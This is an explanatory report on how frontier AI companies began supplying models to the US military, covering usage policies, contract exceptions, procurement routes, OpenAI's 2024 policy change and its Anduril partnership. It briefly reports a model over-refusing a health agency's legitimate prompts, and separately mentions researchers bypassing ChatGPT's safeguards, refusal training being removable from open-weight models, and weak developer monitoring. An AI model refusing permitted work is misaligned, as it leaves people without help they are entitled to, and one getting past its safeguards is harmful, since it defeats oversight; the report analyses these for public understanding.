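# How frontier AI companies began working with the US military, and how the stated uses widened

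## How companies set limits on military use, and how the military obtains their models

The frontier AI companies are the five American companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the start of 2024 they restricted military work or kept away from it. By late 2026 all five had supplied models to the US armed forces, and several had at first described the work as defensive, analytic or humanitarian. Their customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

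The product is a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to answer written requests. Given access to other software, it can also carry out tasks. One officer might give the model a sixty-page personnel file and ask for one page on whether the soldier deserves promotion. Another might give it a target folder, the collected intelligence on a person or place the military may attack, and ask for one page on where the person sleeps. Both officers are using the same function. The company has no separate "target summary" feature to leave out, so if it wants to supply one use and not the other, it has to add a limit through a rule, a contract term or a technical control.

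Much of the public argument depends on a distinction between support uses and combat uses. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), gives forecasting repairs and organising supply lines as examples of support. Combat uses include targeting, which means finding, identifying, choosing and ranking what or whom to attack. The distinction concerns the purpose of the work and gives an engineer very little technical information. Intelligence analysis can serve either purpose, since the same account of troop movements can be used to warn a garrison or to compile a target list. Toh and Ayoub describe a sharper case from a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to direct swarms of drones. One successful team, led by the company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.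 Translation is a mild task for a language model, but here its output would help direct a drone swarm.

### Three levels of use

Claims about what a model is "for" tend to conflate its stated purpose, permitted use, and reported use. The stated purpose is the use a company names publicly when it announces or defends military work. Permitted use is everything the company's policy and contract allow, whether or not anyone mentioned it at the announcement. Reported use is what documents or credible reporting show the military has done with the model.

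A hypothetical case shows how announced, permitted and reported use can change separately. A company announces that its model will help army medics sort requests for supplies. The contract allows any logistics work and forbids targeting, and for a year the medics sort requests. Then the company and the army quietly delete the ban on targeting. This greatly widens the permitted use, but the announcement stays on the company's website and the medics keep sorting requests. Six months later, a newspaper reports that an artillery unit has been using the model to rank targets. Reported use has now widened too, without any breach of the contract. The same use a year earlier would have been a breach, though the newspaper might have reported it in the same way.

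A gap between the stated purpose and the reported use does not by itself prove that anyone broke a promise. The comparison must also include the contract, which outsiders often cannot read. Silence about a use is also weak evidence when the work takes place on a classified network, a government computer system cleared for secret data.

### Four places for a limit

Companies set limits most visibly in their usage policies, which state what customers may not do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its model, Claude, to develop weapons, to build software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or for battlefield management. It covers direct customers as well as people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product. Anthropic alone writes the policy and can revise it. Under one clause, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with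 certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Readers therefore cannot tell from the policy whether the ban on targeting, which applies to ordinary businesses, also applies to the Pentagon.

A contractual exception is a contract term that permits one customer to do what the general policy forbids. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that allow selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, shows how far such terms can depart from the public policy. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber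 operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On paper, changing a contract requires both parties' agreement, but a term that depends on outside law or policy can change in effect without an amendment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes". If the law or a Pentagon policy the clause relies on becomes looser, so does the limit, unless the contract specifies which version applies. OpenAI says its contract does this for the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, though it would first have to find out about the breach.

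Developers can also build limits into the model itself by training it, before release, to decline certain requests. This is attractive for networks the developer cannot see into, because the model can refuse a request without anyone monitoring it. But the model may also refuse requests it should allow. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. It is at least as easy to imagine a model accepting a request it should decline, since a target folder with a neutrally worded request may look like any other long document.

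Ordinarily, only the developer can change this training, and only before delivery. The district court treated it as undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations. The customer can still negotiate over what it receives. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Pentagon papers that contain such a request, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. The request does not show that OpenAI supplied such a system, and OpenAI had stated in February 2026 that it was not supplying models without safety training.

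The Pentagon has a serious objection to leaving this layer with the developer. Even if nobody can tamper with the current model, the military will want later ones, and it cannot determine a model's dispositions by inspecting its files. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a May 2026 hearing in a related appeal, Judge Katsas set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and focused on the simpler concern that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, noting that all such models are opaque. In September the appeals court upheld a parallel designation.

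The remaining check is monitoring by the developer. On commercial services, companies run classifiers, smaller programs that score requests for signs of forbidden use, and staff can suspend accounts. Military versions may have much less monitoring. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic supplies to national security agencies, has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". If a unit breached the policy, the military could know, but Anthropic would have to learn of it from someone else.

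OpenAI describes a stronger arrangement for its own classified work. It says that it runs and updates the classifiers, keeps full control over the other safeguards, and involves security-cleared staff, so that it can independently verify that the military respects OpenAI's exclusions. If this works as described, OpenAI can detect a breach and perhaps stop it, which no policy or contract achieves alone. But OpenAI published the description the day after it reached the agreement, so it is evidence only of the system's design. Only operating experience could show how much the classifiers and cleared staff catch.

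### Four routes into the military

How much control a developer keeps depends a good deal on how the military obtains the model. A company that contracts directly with the Pentagon can negotiate its restrictions into the contract. It can also insist on running the model itself, as OpenAI says it did. But a direct contract does not guarantee that the company will run the model. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, yet it had no further part in deployment on Pentagon systems after handing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

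A second route is through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and offers other firms' models on its machines. Anthropic has made Claude available to government customers through Amazon's marketplaces. For secret work, the provider needs a separate cloud. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one that connects directly to SIPRNet, the military's secret network, and is operated by cleared US citizens. The developer still decides which models to hand over and on what terms, but the cloud company and its military customer operate everything after that. The developer can't monitor how its models are used there unless it has negotiated access.

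The military can also obtain a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own military product. The best-known example is Palantir, a data-analysis company. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) names it among the contractors through which Anthropic has served the government since 2024. The integrator decides what data the model receives and what happens to its answers, and the military user may never deal with the developer. For Pentagon work, it was these contractors that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The developer's limits on military use then depend on two agreements, its own with the integrator and the integrator's with the Pentagon, and a restriction missing from the second may never reach the user.

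Developers have the least control over open-weight models. The company publishes the model's files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, including on a network with no outside connection. The developer can set legal limits through a licence and decline to publish the next version, but it cannot recall the files or see any prompts, and a competent engineering team can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. OpenAI argues that its agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, partly because its models stay in the cloud and such a weapon would need the model on an "edge device", a computer on board or close by. An open-weight model could run on such a device if it were small enough.

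### Security levels and prototype agreements

A cloud service also needs security approval before it may handle the military's data. The Pentagon sorts data into Impact Levels based on how sensitive the information is and how much damage its loss or corruption would do. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines these levels. It comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's computing. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information that needs extra protection, along with unclassified data from national security systems. Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to secret, while top secret work falls under other rules. At Level 6, the provider must hold a federal contract and keep the infrastructure separate from that of its other customers, and users connect over SIPRNet or another approved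 circuit.

An Impact Level governs where data may go but does not limit what the military may do with a model's answers. The legal definition of a national security system includes both equipment integral to a weapon and the command and control of forces, so Level 5 approval can cover much more than office work, even though every document involved is unclassified. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI product joined the tools approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. Neither approval shows whether the work is support or combat.

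The Pentagon often pays AI companies through a prototype agreement, formally an "other transaction agreement", which lets it build and test something new outside the ordinary procurement rules. Its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are of this type. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, explains that the parties negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper". That suits companies that have never sold to the military and would object to its accounting requirements. It also means that no standard text determines whether an agreement includes a developer's restrictions. GAO warns of reduced accountability and transparency. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024.

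The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines "prototype" broadly. The term includes a pilot or new application of commercial technology for defence purposes, which covers a chatbot trial. If the Pentagon expects a project to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, a senior contracting official must find in writing that a prototype agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify Congress 30 days ahead.

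If the Pentagon chose the participants by competition and they completed the prototype, it may award them a follow-on production contract without another competition. The statute defines such a contract as one that carries the results into "continued or expanded use". A follow-on expected to cost over $100 million requires a written finding that the method is essential to critical national security objectives, and notice to Congress when the official makes the award. The rationale is that a company which has proved its product should not have to win the same work twice. The drawback is that a competition for a modest trial can decide who supplies a much larger programme. GAO found that the Pentagon could not say how often this happens, because it does not systematically track the standard contracts that result from prototypes.

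Headlines about these deals usually give the ceiling, which is the most an agreement may pay. The obligated amount, which is the money the government has committed so far, can be far lower. The Army once gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement for augmented-reality headsets with a ceiling of $21.9 billion, and later cut both the programme and the ceiling. GAO counted $1.7 billion in obligations under all of Microsoft's agreements of this type from fiscal year 2021 through 2024. The $200 million figure for Anthropic's 2025 agreement was also a ceiling.

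## OpenAI removes its ban on military use, January 2024

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's main restriction on military work was its usage policy, which prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" without replacing it, and changed the general prohibition to an instruction not to harm oneself or others. The new policy still banned developing weapons and now also banned using them. It also prohibited injuring others, destroying property and breaching the security of a service or system without authorisation.

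The bans on weapons and injury still applied to soldiers. But armed forces also pay staff, order fuel, translate documents, analyse intelligence and plan operations, and the new policy did not explicitly prohibit any of these activities. Under the old wording, an OpenAI employee could have declined an army's inquiry by pointing to the word "military", but now somebody had to judge what the army would do with the model.

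OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 update only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services. The public learned of the deletion on 12 January from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI at first presented the change as editorial. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, since everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix called "Don't harm others" broad but easily grasped. For a military customer, however, the new wording was less clear than the old. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, saying only that the listed harms were prohibited for every user, including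 the military.

OpenAI soon gave a more specific reason for the change. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) records that by 14 January OpenAI was saying it already worked with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, the freely shared code on which much critical infrastructure depends. OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed this. It also listed what remained forbidden: using its tools to harm people, develop weapons, carry out communications surveillance, injure others or destroy property. In the same statement, which The Washington Times (2024) also printed, OpenAI gave its goal as "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Besides clarifying the policy, OpenAI wanted to be able to talk to national security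 agencies about work it had not yet defined.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, defended the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) quotes Makanju describing the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". Makanju said many people had thought it ruled out uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world", and gave two examples, the DARPA work and early talks with the US government about helping to prevent suicide among veterans.

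Makanju also made the broader argument that democracies need to lead in this technology, Stars and Stripes reported. Cybersecurity and suicide prevention are easy to defend individually, but this argument would justify almost any military use by the United States or its allies.

### Whether the old ban stood in the way

OpenAI had announced in August 2023 that it was joining DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws. It worked with a Pentagon agency for about five months while its ban on "military and warfare" use was in force. If the ban was as sweeping as Makanju said, OpenAI was helping with work it forbade its customers to do.

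The old policy could be read as having permitted the contest all along. It named the military as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and repairing open-source software carries little such risk. The leading contestants were also researchers from universities and companies, not soldiers. On this reading, one clarifying sentence would have settled the matter.

The veterans example fits the stated problem even less well. Veterans have left the armed forces, and helping to prevent their suicides is not warfare in any ordinary sense. Such a tool was more likely to break a different rule in the February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), which prohibited telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat it. Deleting the word "military" would not have settled whether a model could assess a suicidal person.

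OpenAI's claim that the rule was unclear is more defensible, though the company had passed up a chance to explain it. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, talked publicly about using ChatGPT-like tools to help its analysts. The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in that case. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023).

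A strict ban would also have prevented some useful work. In October 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, said that DARPA-funded researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb. A developer would want to know about such a weakness. When The Washington Times asked whether DARPA had broken the rules, OpenAI replied that it had changed them to make them clearer.

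OpenAI could have kept the ban and written a narrow exception for defensive cybersecurity and health projects. Anthropic later did something similar with its contractual exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis. Under this approach each new use needs a fresh decision, and a company that does not yet know what the military wants can't draft all its exceptions in advance, but this drawback is manageable. OpenAI's policy that took effect in November 2026 bars national security uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them, and lets it grant exceptions to one partner for one use. The two Davos examples required no more than that, so they explain why OpenAI wanted to change the rule but not why it removed the whole ban. Its wish to discuss work it had not yet defined explains the removal much better.

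### The criticism of a ban on weapons alone

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, told The Intercept that OpenAI had chosen a notable moment to delete the words, given the use of AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza. Myers West also said the new language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it.

Lucy Suchman, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, argued that changing the ban from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons, narrowly defined. But a weapon is part of a larger system, including the command network through which officers decide where to fire. Suchman considered it disingenuous for a company to supply such a network and deny any part in the use of weapons.

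Semafor gave an example from the war in Ukraine, where software analyses large amounts of data and quickly alerts artillery crews to nearby Russian targets. OpenAI could supply a model for such software, and so help crews fire faster, without developing a weapon.

OpenAI answered that its policy still forbade anyone to use its tools to injure people. It could fairly add that a ban on military customers excludes much harmless work. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, made this point in an interview that Army Technology carried from another publication, giving budgeting tools as an example. This is a good argument for letting an army use a model for its accounts, but it does not answer Suchman's objection, which concerns work much closer to the fighting. To answer that, OpenAI would have had to say how indirect a contribution to someone's injury could be before the ban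 stopped applying. Felix had declined to say how far the ban applied to military use.

### What came of the two examples

DARPA completed its AI Cyber Challenge and published the results. The organisers planted security flaws in real open-source programs. Each team built an automated system that had to find the flaws, prove they were real and write patches to fix them. The scoring favoured quick, working patches. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams.

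At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final a year later, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. Early coverage, including an article by CyberScoop, gave rates of 77% and 61% because DARPA had at first counted 70 planted flaws.

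In the 2025 final, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, compared with one at the semifinal. Six were in C programs and twelve in Java. The teams supplied patches for eleven of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. Running everything in the final cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $152 per successful task, excluding the cost of developing the systems and the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

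Four teams publicly released their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. DARPA also added $1.4 million in prizes for building the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses. Attackers can also use a system that finds flaws, but the contest rewarded repairs, and the teams were reporting the real flaws to the people who maintain the software. In this case, the work matched what OpenAI described in January 2024. It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's models contributed, since every team also had credits from Anthropic and Google.

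Much less is known about the talks on veteran suicide, one of the two examples OpenAI used to justify the change. Makanju gave no details at Davos, and reports differ even on who was talking. Bloomberg wrote of initial talks with "the US government", while Stars and Stripes wrote that OpenAI had teamed up with the Defense Department. In October 2024, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) still called the initiative "unspecified". Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), published the same month, reviewed the company's defence work without mentioning it. None of these accounts records a project that came out of the talks, and no other result is known, though the press might have missed a small trial.

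### What the Pentagon could get through Microsoft

Microsoft's rules also mattered, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, resold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare", Microsoft began offering GPT-4 to US government customers. It suggested using the model to answer research questions, write code and summarise field reports. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models.

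Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* describes Pentagon experiments on Azure in 2023 as an apparent workaround. It relays a 2026 WIRED report based on unnamed sources. "Workaround" suggests that someone meant to evade the ban, which the known facts do not establish. Microsoft said its own terms of service covered the product. If so, OpenAI's policy change in January 2024 made very little difference to a Pentagon office that bought through Azure, and mainly removed the awkward contrast between what OpenAI forbade and what Microsoft was selling.

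In July 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required meaningful human oversight and limited customers to the uses they had declared. It barred ongoing surveillance of individuals without their consent and prohibited activities that "significantly harm" people or society, but no clause named military use or weapons. The code did not specify whether the rule on harm covered targeting or only unlawful violence, so a Pentagon customer could read it either way.

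Microsoft's sales material covered uses well beyond summarising reports. In October 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both gave presentations at an AI training seminar hosted by the US Space Force. In its slides, Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training "battle management systems", according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and to coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. Microsoft did not explain in the slides how the training would work. A program that recognises tank columns from the air, for example, has to learn from many pictures of them, and generated pictures would probably be used to make up for a shortage of real ones.

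Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only a potential use and that it had not begun any such work, although the slide listed it among "common" uses. Liz Bourgeous, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company had no part in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Defense Department and had no evidence of such a use. Bourgeous also cited OpenAI's ban on weapons and injury, but this offered little assurance because Microsoft said that its own policies would govern any use of OpenAI's tools under a Microsoft contract. Suchman said it would be spurious to treat making training images as separate from fighting, since the images would help an army prepare to fight. The pitch shows what Microsoft was willing to sell, but it is not evidence that the military ever used DALL-E this way.

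Access widened during 2024. In August, Microsoft and the integrator Palantir announced that they would bundle their services for US military and intelligence customers, with GPT-4 among the models (Meyer, 2024, *Microsoft’s new alliance and Anduril’s sky-high $14 billion valuation show defense tech*). They intended the service for classified networks, but the security approvals came later. Azure OpenAI Service was approved for sensitive unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5, in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The approvals for secret and top secret data followed in early 2025.

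The Associated Press (2025) found from internal company information that the Israeli military's combined use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. This increase gives some idea of how heavily an army at war could use the same suppliers. Makanju had said at Davos that OpenAI was focusing on American agencies, but Microsoft also had foreign customers.

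The first confirmed purchase for an American combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US operations around the world, came in the autumn. A document dated 30 September 2024, which The Intercept obtained, explains why US Africa Command wanted to buy Azure services from Microsoft without considering other suppliers. It lists "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Azure essential. The command argued that without Microsoft's AI tools it would struggle to draw useful conclusions from vast amounts of data, which could delay decisions and weaken its awareness of threats in Africa. The purchase was worth less than $15 million and covered general cloud computing as well as OpenAI's models.

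The document shows the purchase and its purpose but gives little detail about how the command would use the models. That purpose, analysing data about threats, is already quite different from the examples given at Davos. For a command that carries out drone strikes, it could mean tracking a coup or choosing a target, and the document does not rule out either.

OpenAI responded that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. This accurately described the contract, but OpenAI was by then seeking military customers of its own. Lazzaro noted that it had teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. On 24 October, the day before The Intercept reported the purchase, OpenAI had also published a statement of the values that would guide its national security work.

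## OpenAI and Anduril: from cyber defence to shooting down drones

OpenAI published its statement of 24 October 2024 on the day the White House issued a memorandum about the government's use of AI for national security. OpenAI (2024) named four values that would guide its own work in the field. Democratic values covered freedom, individual rights and broad access to the technology. Safety meant protecting people from harm. Responsibility meant using AI for the common good and keeping to the company's bans on causing harm, and accountability meant oversight and clear guidelines for use. Values this general rule out very little. A company can want to protect people from harm and still not know what to do when protecting some people involves harming others, as it normally does in war.

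OpenAI was more specific about procedure. Its Product Policy and National Security teams would lead a formal review of every proposed use against the usage policy and the four values. But OpenAI did not commit to publishing the results, so outsiders would learn only of the approved uses it chose to announce.

The statement also said that, besides its work with DARPA, OpenAI already had a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and that staff at the US Agency for International Development were using ChatGPT to reduce administrative work. For the future, OpenAI suggested scientific research, logistics, translation, summarisation, and studying and reducing civilian harm. It did not mention air defence, the focus of its next partnership. However, these uses were only examples, and OpenAI also wrote that AI could help democracies "deter adversaries", which suggests a wider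 range of uses.

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on defences against drones. Anduril is a weapons maker that was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push into defence up to then. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

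### How a counter-drone system works

Stone and Jain, reporting for Reuters, described a counter-drone system as one that detects drones and intercepts them in the air. Radar picks up a moving object, a camera may show its shape, and a radio receiver may catch the signal between a drone and its pilot. Each sensor gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture, and a small drone can look like a large bird on radar alone. Software then combines the readings, so that three reports of one object do not appear as three objects, and classifies the object as hostile, friendly or harmless. An operator usually decides how to respond, but when time is very short the decision may follow a pre-set rule. An interceptor then destroys the drone, or a jammer cuts its radio link or navigation signal.

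Anduril's Lattice software connects these steps. It combines data from many sensors and machines into one shared picture, which operators can use to direct their equipment. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had been experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East. It also suggested that the partnership might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract for Anduril to build software that quickly organises huge volumes of battlefield data.

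The announcement mainly described uses for OpenAI's models between detecting a drone and deciding whether to fire. In the press release, reprinted in full by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said they would explore using the models to combine time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their awareness of the situation. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that the tools would help operators assess threats more quickly and accurately. The companies also wanted to improve the system's ability to "detect, assess and respond" to threats in real time. Responding includes shooting, but the phrase described the counter-drone system as a whole. The companies neither said that a model would decide when to fire nor ruled it out.

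Suppose that radar at a base shows an object approaching at 150 kilometres an hour. A model could combine camera footage, the radio log, the day's flight schedule and last week's intelligence reports into an assessment that the object matches no friendly flight and resembles a known type of attack drone. The operator has perhaps a minute to decide, and fires. A person made the decision, but based it mostly on the model's assessment. If the schedule was out of date and the model failed to detect this, the operator may have shot down a drone from the same base.

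The companies also planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations against them. An ordinary language model was probably trained on few records of how drones behave on approach, so this data could make its assessments much more useful. The training would also involve OpenAI more closely in the military work, because it would be helping to adapt a model specifically for air defence. A company that sells only general access to a model can say that the customer chose the use. The companies did not specify who would control the trained models, or whether the models would run in OpenAI's cloud or on Anduril's equipment near the sensors.

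### The case for calling it defensive

In a statement quoted by AI News, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the partnership was consistent with the company's policies and did not involve developing "systems designed to harm others". OpenAI also said that its technology would not go into Anduril's other weapons systems.

There is a good argument for this position. An attack drone carries explosives but no crew, so shooting it down may save the people below and normally injures nobody, unless debris or a stray shot hits someone. The soldiers will defend themselves with or without OpenAI's help, and better information makes them less likely to let a hostile drone through or fire at something harmless. On this view, the project continued the work for DARPA, in which language models had also helped defenders respond to attacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement that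 the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel".

The spokesperson's argument fits the purpose of OpenAI's policy better than its wording. The January 2024 policy still prohibited developing or using weapons and destroying property. A drone is property, and an interceptor that destroys it is a weapon in the ordinary sense. The spokesperson in effect replaced these separate bans with one test, whether the system was designed to harm people. This is reasonable if the bans on weapons and property damage exist only to protect people. But a customer reading the policy could not have known that it allowed work on some weapons, and OpenAI did not add this to the text when it announced the partnership.

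### Crewed aircraft and attack

The press release cast doubt on whether the targets would always be unmanned. The companies said US and allied forces faced threats from drones and also from "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with people aboard. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, spoke of urgent gaps in air defence across the world, and air defence covers more than drones. The companies also said the partnership would focus on counter-drone systems, so the mention of crewed aircraft is not evidence of a plan to shoot them down. But they did not commit to targeting only drones, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* described drone defence as only the "initial focus".

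A system meant only for drones still has to recognise crewed aircraft so that it doesn't fire at a friendly helicopter, for example. The same software could also be used to identify helicopters as targets. Its use would depend on the rule or order applied after identification, which OpenAI would not control.

A force attacking on the ground also has to detect objects, combine reports about them and decide which are hostile. An air-defence crew might trace a drone back to the field where it took off, and the pilot may well still be there. If the crew passes that location to an artillery unit, information gathered for defence is then used for targeting, without anyone changing the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* called the distinction between offence and defence blurry, and OpenAI rejected that distinction in 2026.

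This objection has limits. Almost any useful military software could help an attack in some way, and a model trained on data about drones would probably need more training before it was much use for finding tanks. OpenAI could also have restricted the work through its agreement with Anduril, the integrator. The assurance about Anduril's other weapons systems suggests that OpenAI intended some restriction of this kind. But the companies did not describe the contract terms or any way to check that they were followed. They wrote of "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols" without saying who would oversee the work or what the protocols required.

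### Objections inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees raised these problems on the day of the announcement. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report based on messages from the company's internal discussion forums. Employees doubted that OpenAI could confine the technology to defence against drones, and asked how it would prevent use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. They also wanted more transparency. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Other employees supported the partnership, and the report does not establish how many were on each side.

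When employees asked what would stop other uses, OpenAI's executives quickly replied that the work with Anduril concerned defensive systems only. This explained what the company intended but didn't answer the employees' question. The executives also argued that democratically elected governments needed access to advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless.

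Some employees responded that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies. Their point applied to this partnership because the companies had said it would protect "U.S. and allied" forces. It shows that selling to an elected government does not guarantee that only elected governments will use the product. It does not refute the executives' argument, because a democracy may need good air defences even if some of its allies are authoritarian. But the executives' argument, like Makanju's at Davos about democratic leadership, would also justify far more than air defence, including help with attack drones, which OpenAI said it was not providing.

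### What came of the partnership

In December 2024 the companies promised only to explore what the models could do, and it is not publicly known whether troops now use anything that resulted. The nearest candidate is an Army programme from 2025. Ames (2025) reported in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* on 15 October that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, the part of a weapon system that works out how to aim at a moving target and when to shoot. The Army ran the competition with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and evaluated the entries in what it called a realistic operational environment. The Army then planned to refine Anduril's system and integrate it into its wider defences against drones.

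The Army's notice does not mention OpenAI, though a short notice about a winning contractor would not necessarily list its suppliers. The subject and timing of the award are consistent with OpenAI's involvement, as it came ten months after the two companies announced their partnership. But Anduril was already in the counter-drone business and could have won with its own software, so OpenAI's part in the winning system, if it had one, is unknown. If one of OpenAI's models was involved, fire control would bring it closer to the act of shooting than the threat assessment the companies had described.

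### The drone-swarm contest

OpenAI's next reported work with drones was to help the US military command its own. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Navy opened the $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (DIU, 2026) describes the product as a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest proceeded in "sprints" of increasing difficulty, and a company that failed one could not enter the next. Successful companies were to move immediately into follow-on contracts so that the military could field their systems at scale.

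Breaking Defense (2026) explained that an unmanned vehicle normally needs at least one trained operator to control it remotely through all but the most basic tasks. The attraction of an "orchestrator" is that one ordinary service member could give a whole group of vehicles a broad command in plain English. DroneDJ (2026) pointed out that this is far more complex than programming a drone to follow a fixed path. Drones in a swarm have to share information and adapt when some are lost, often while the enemy is jamming their communications and satellite navigation. Each one must therefore carry a good deal of computing power and act partly by itself.

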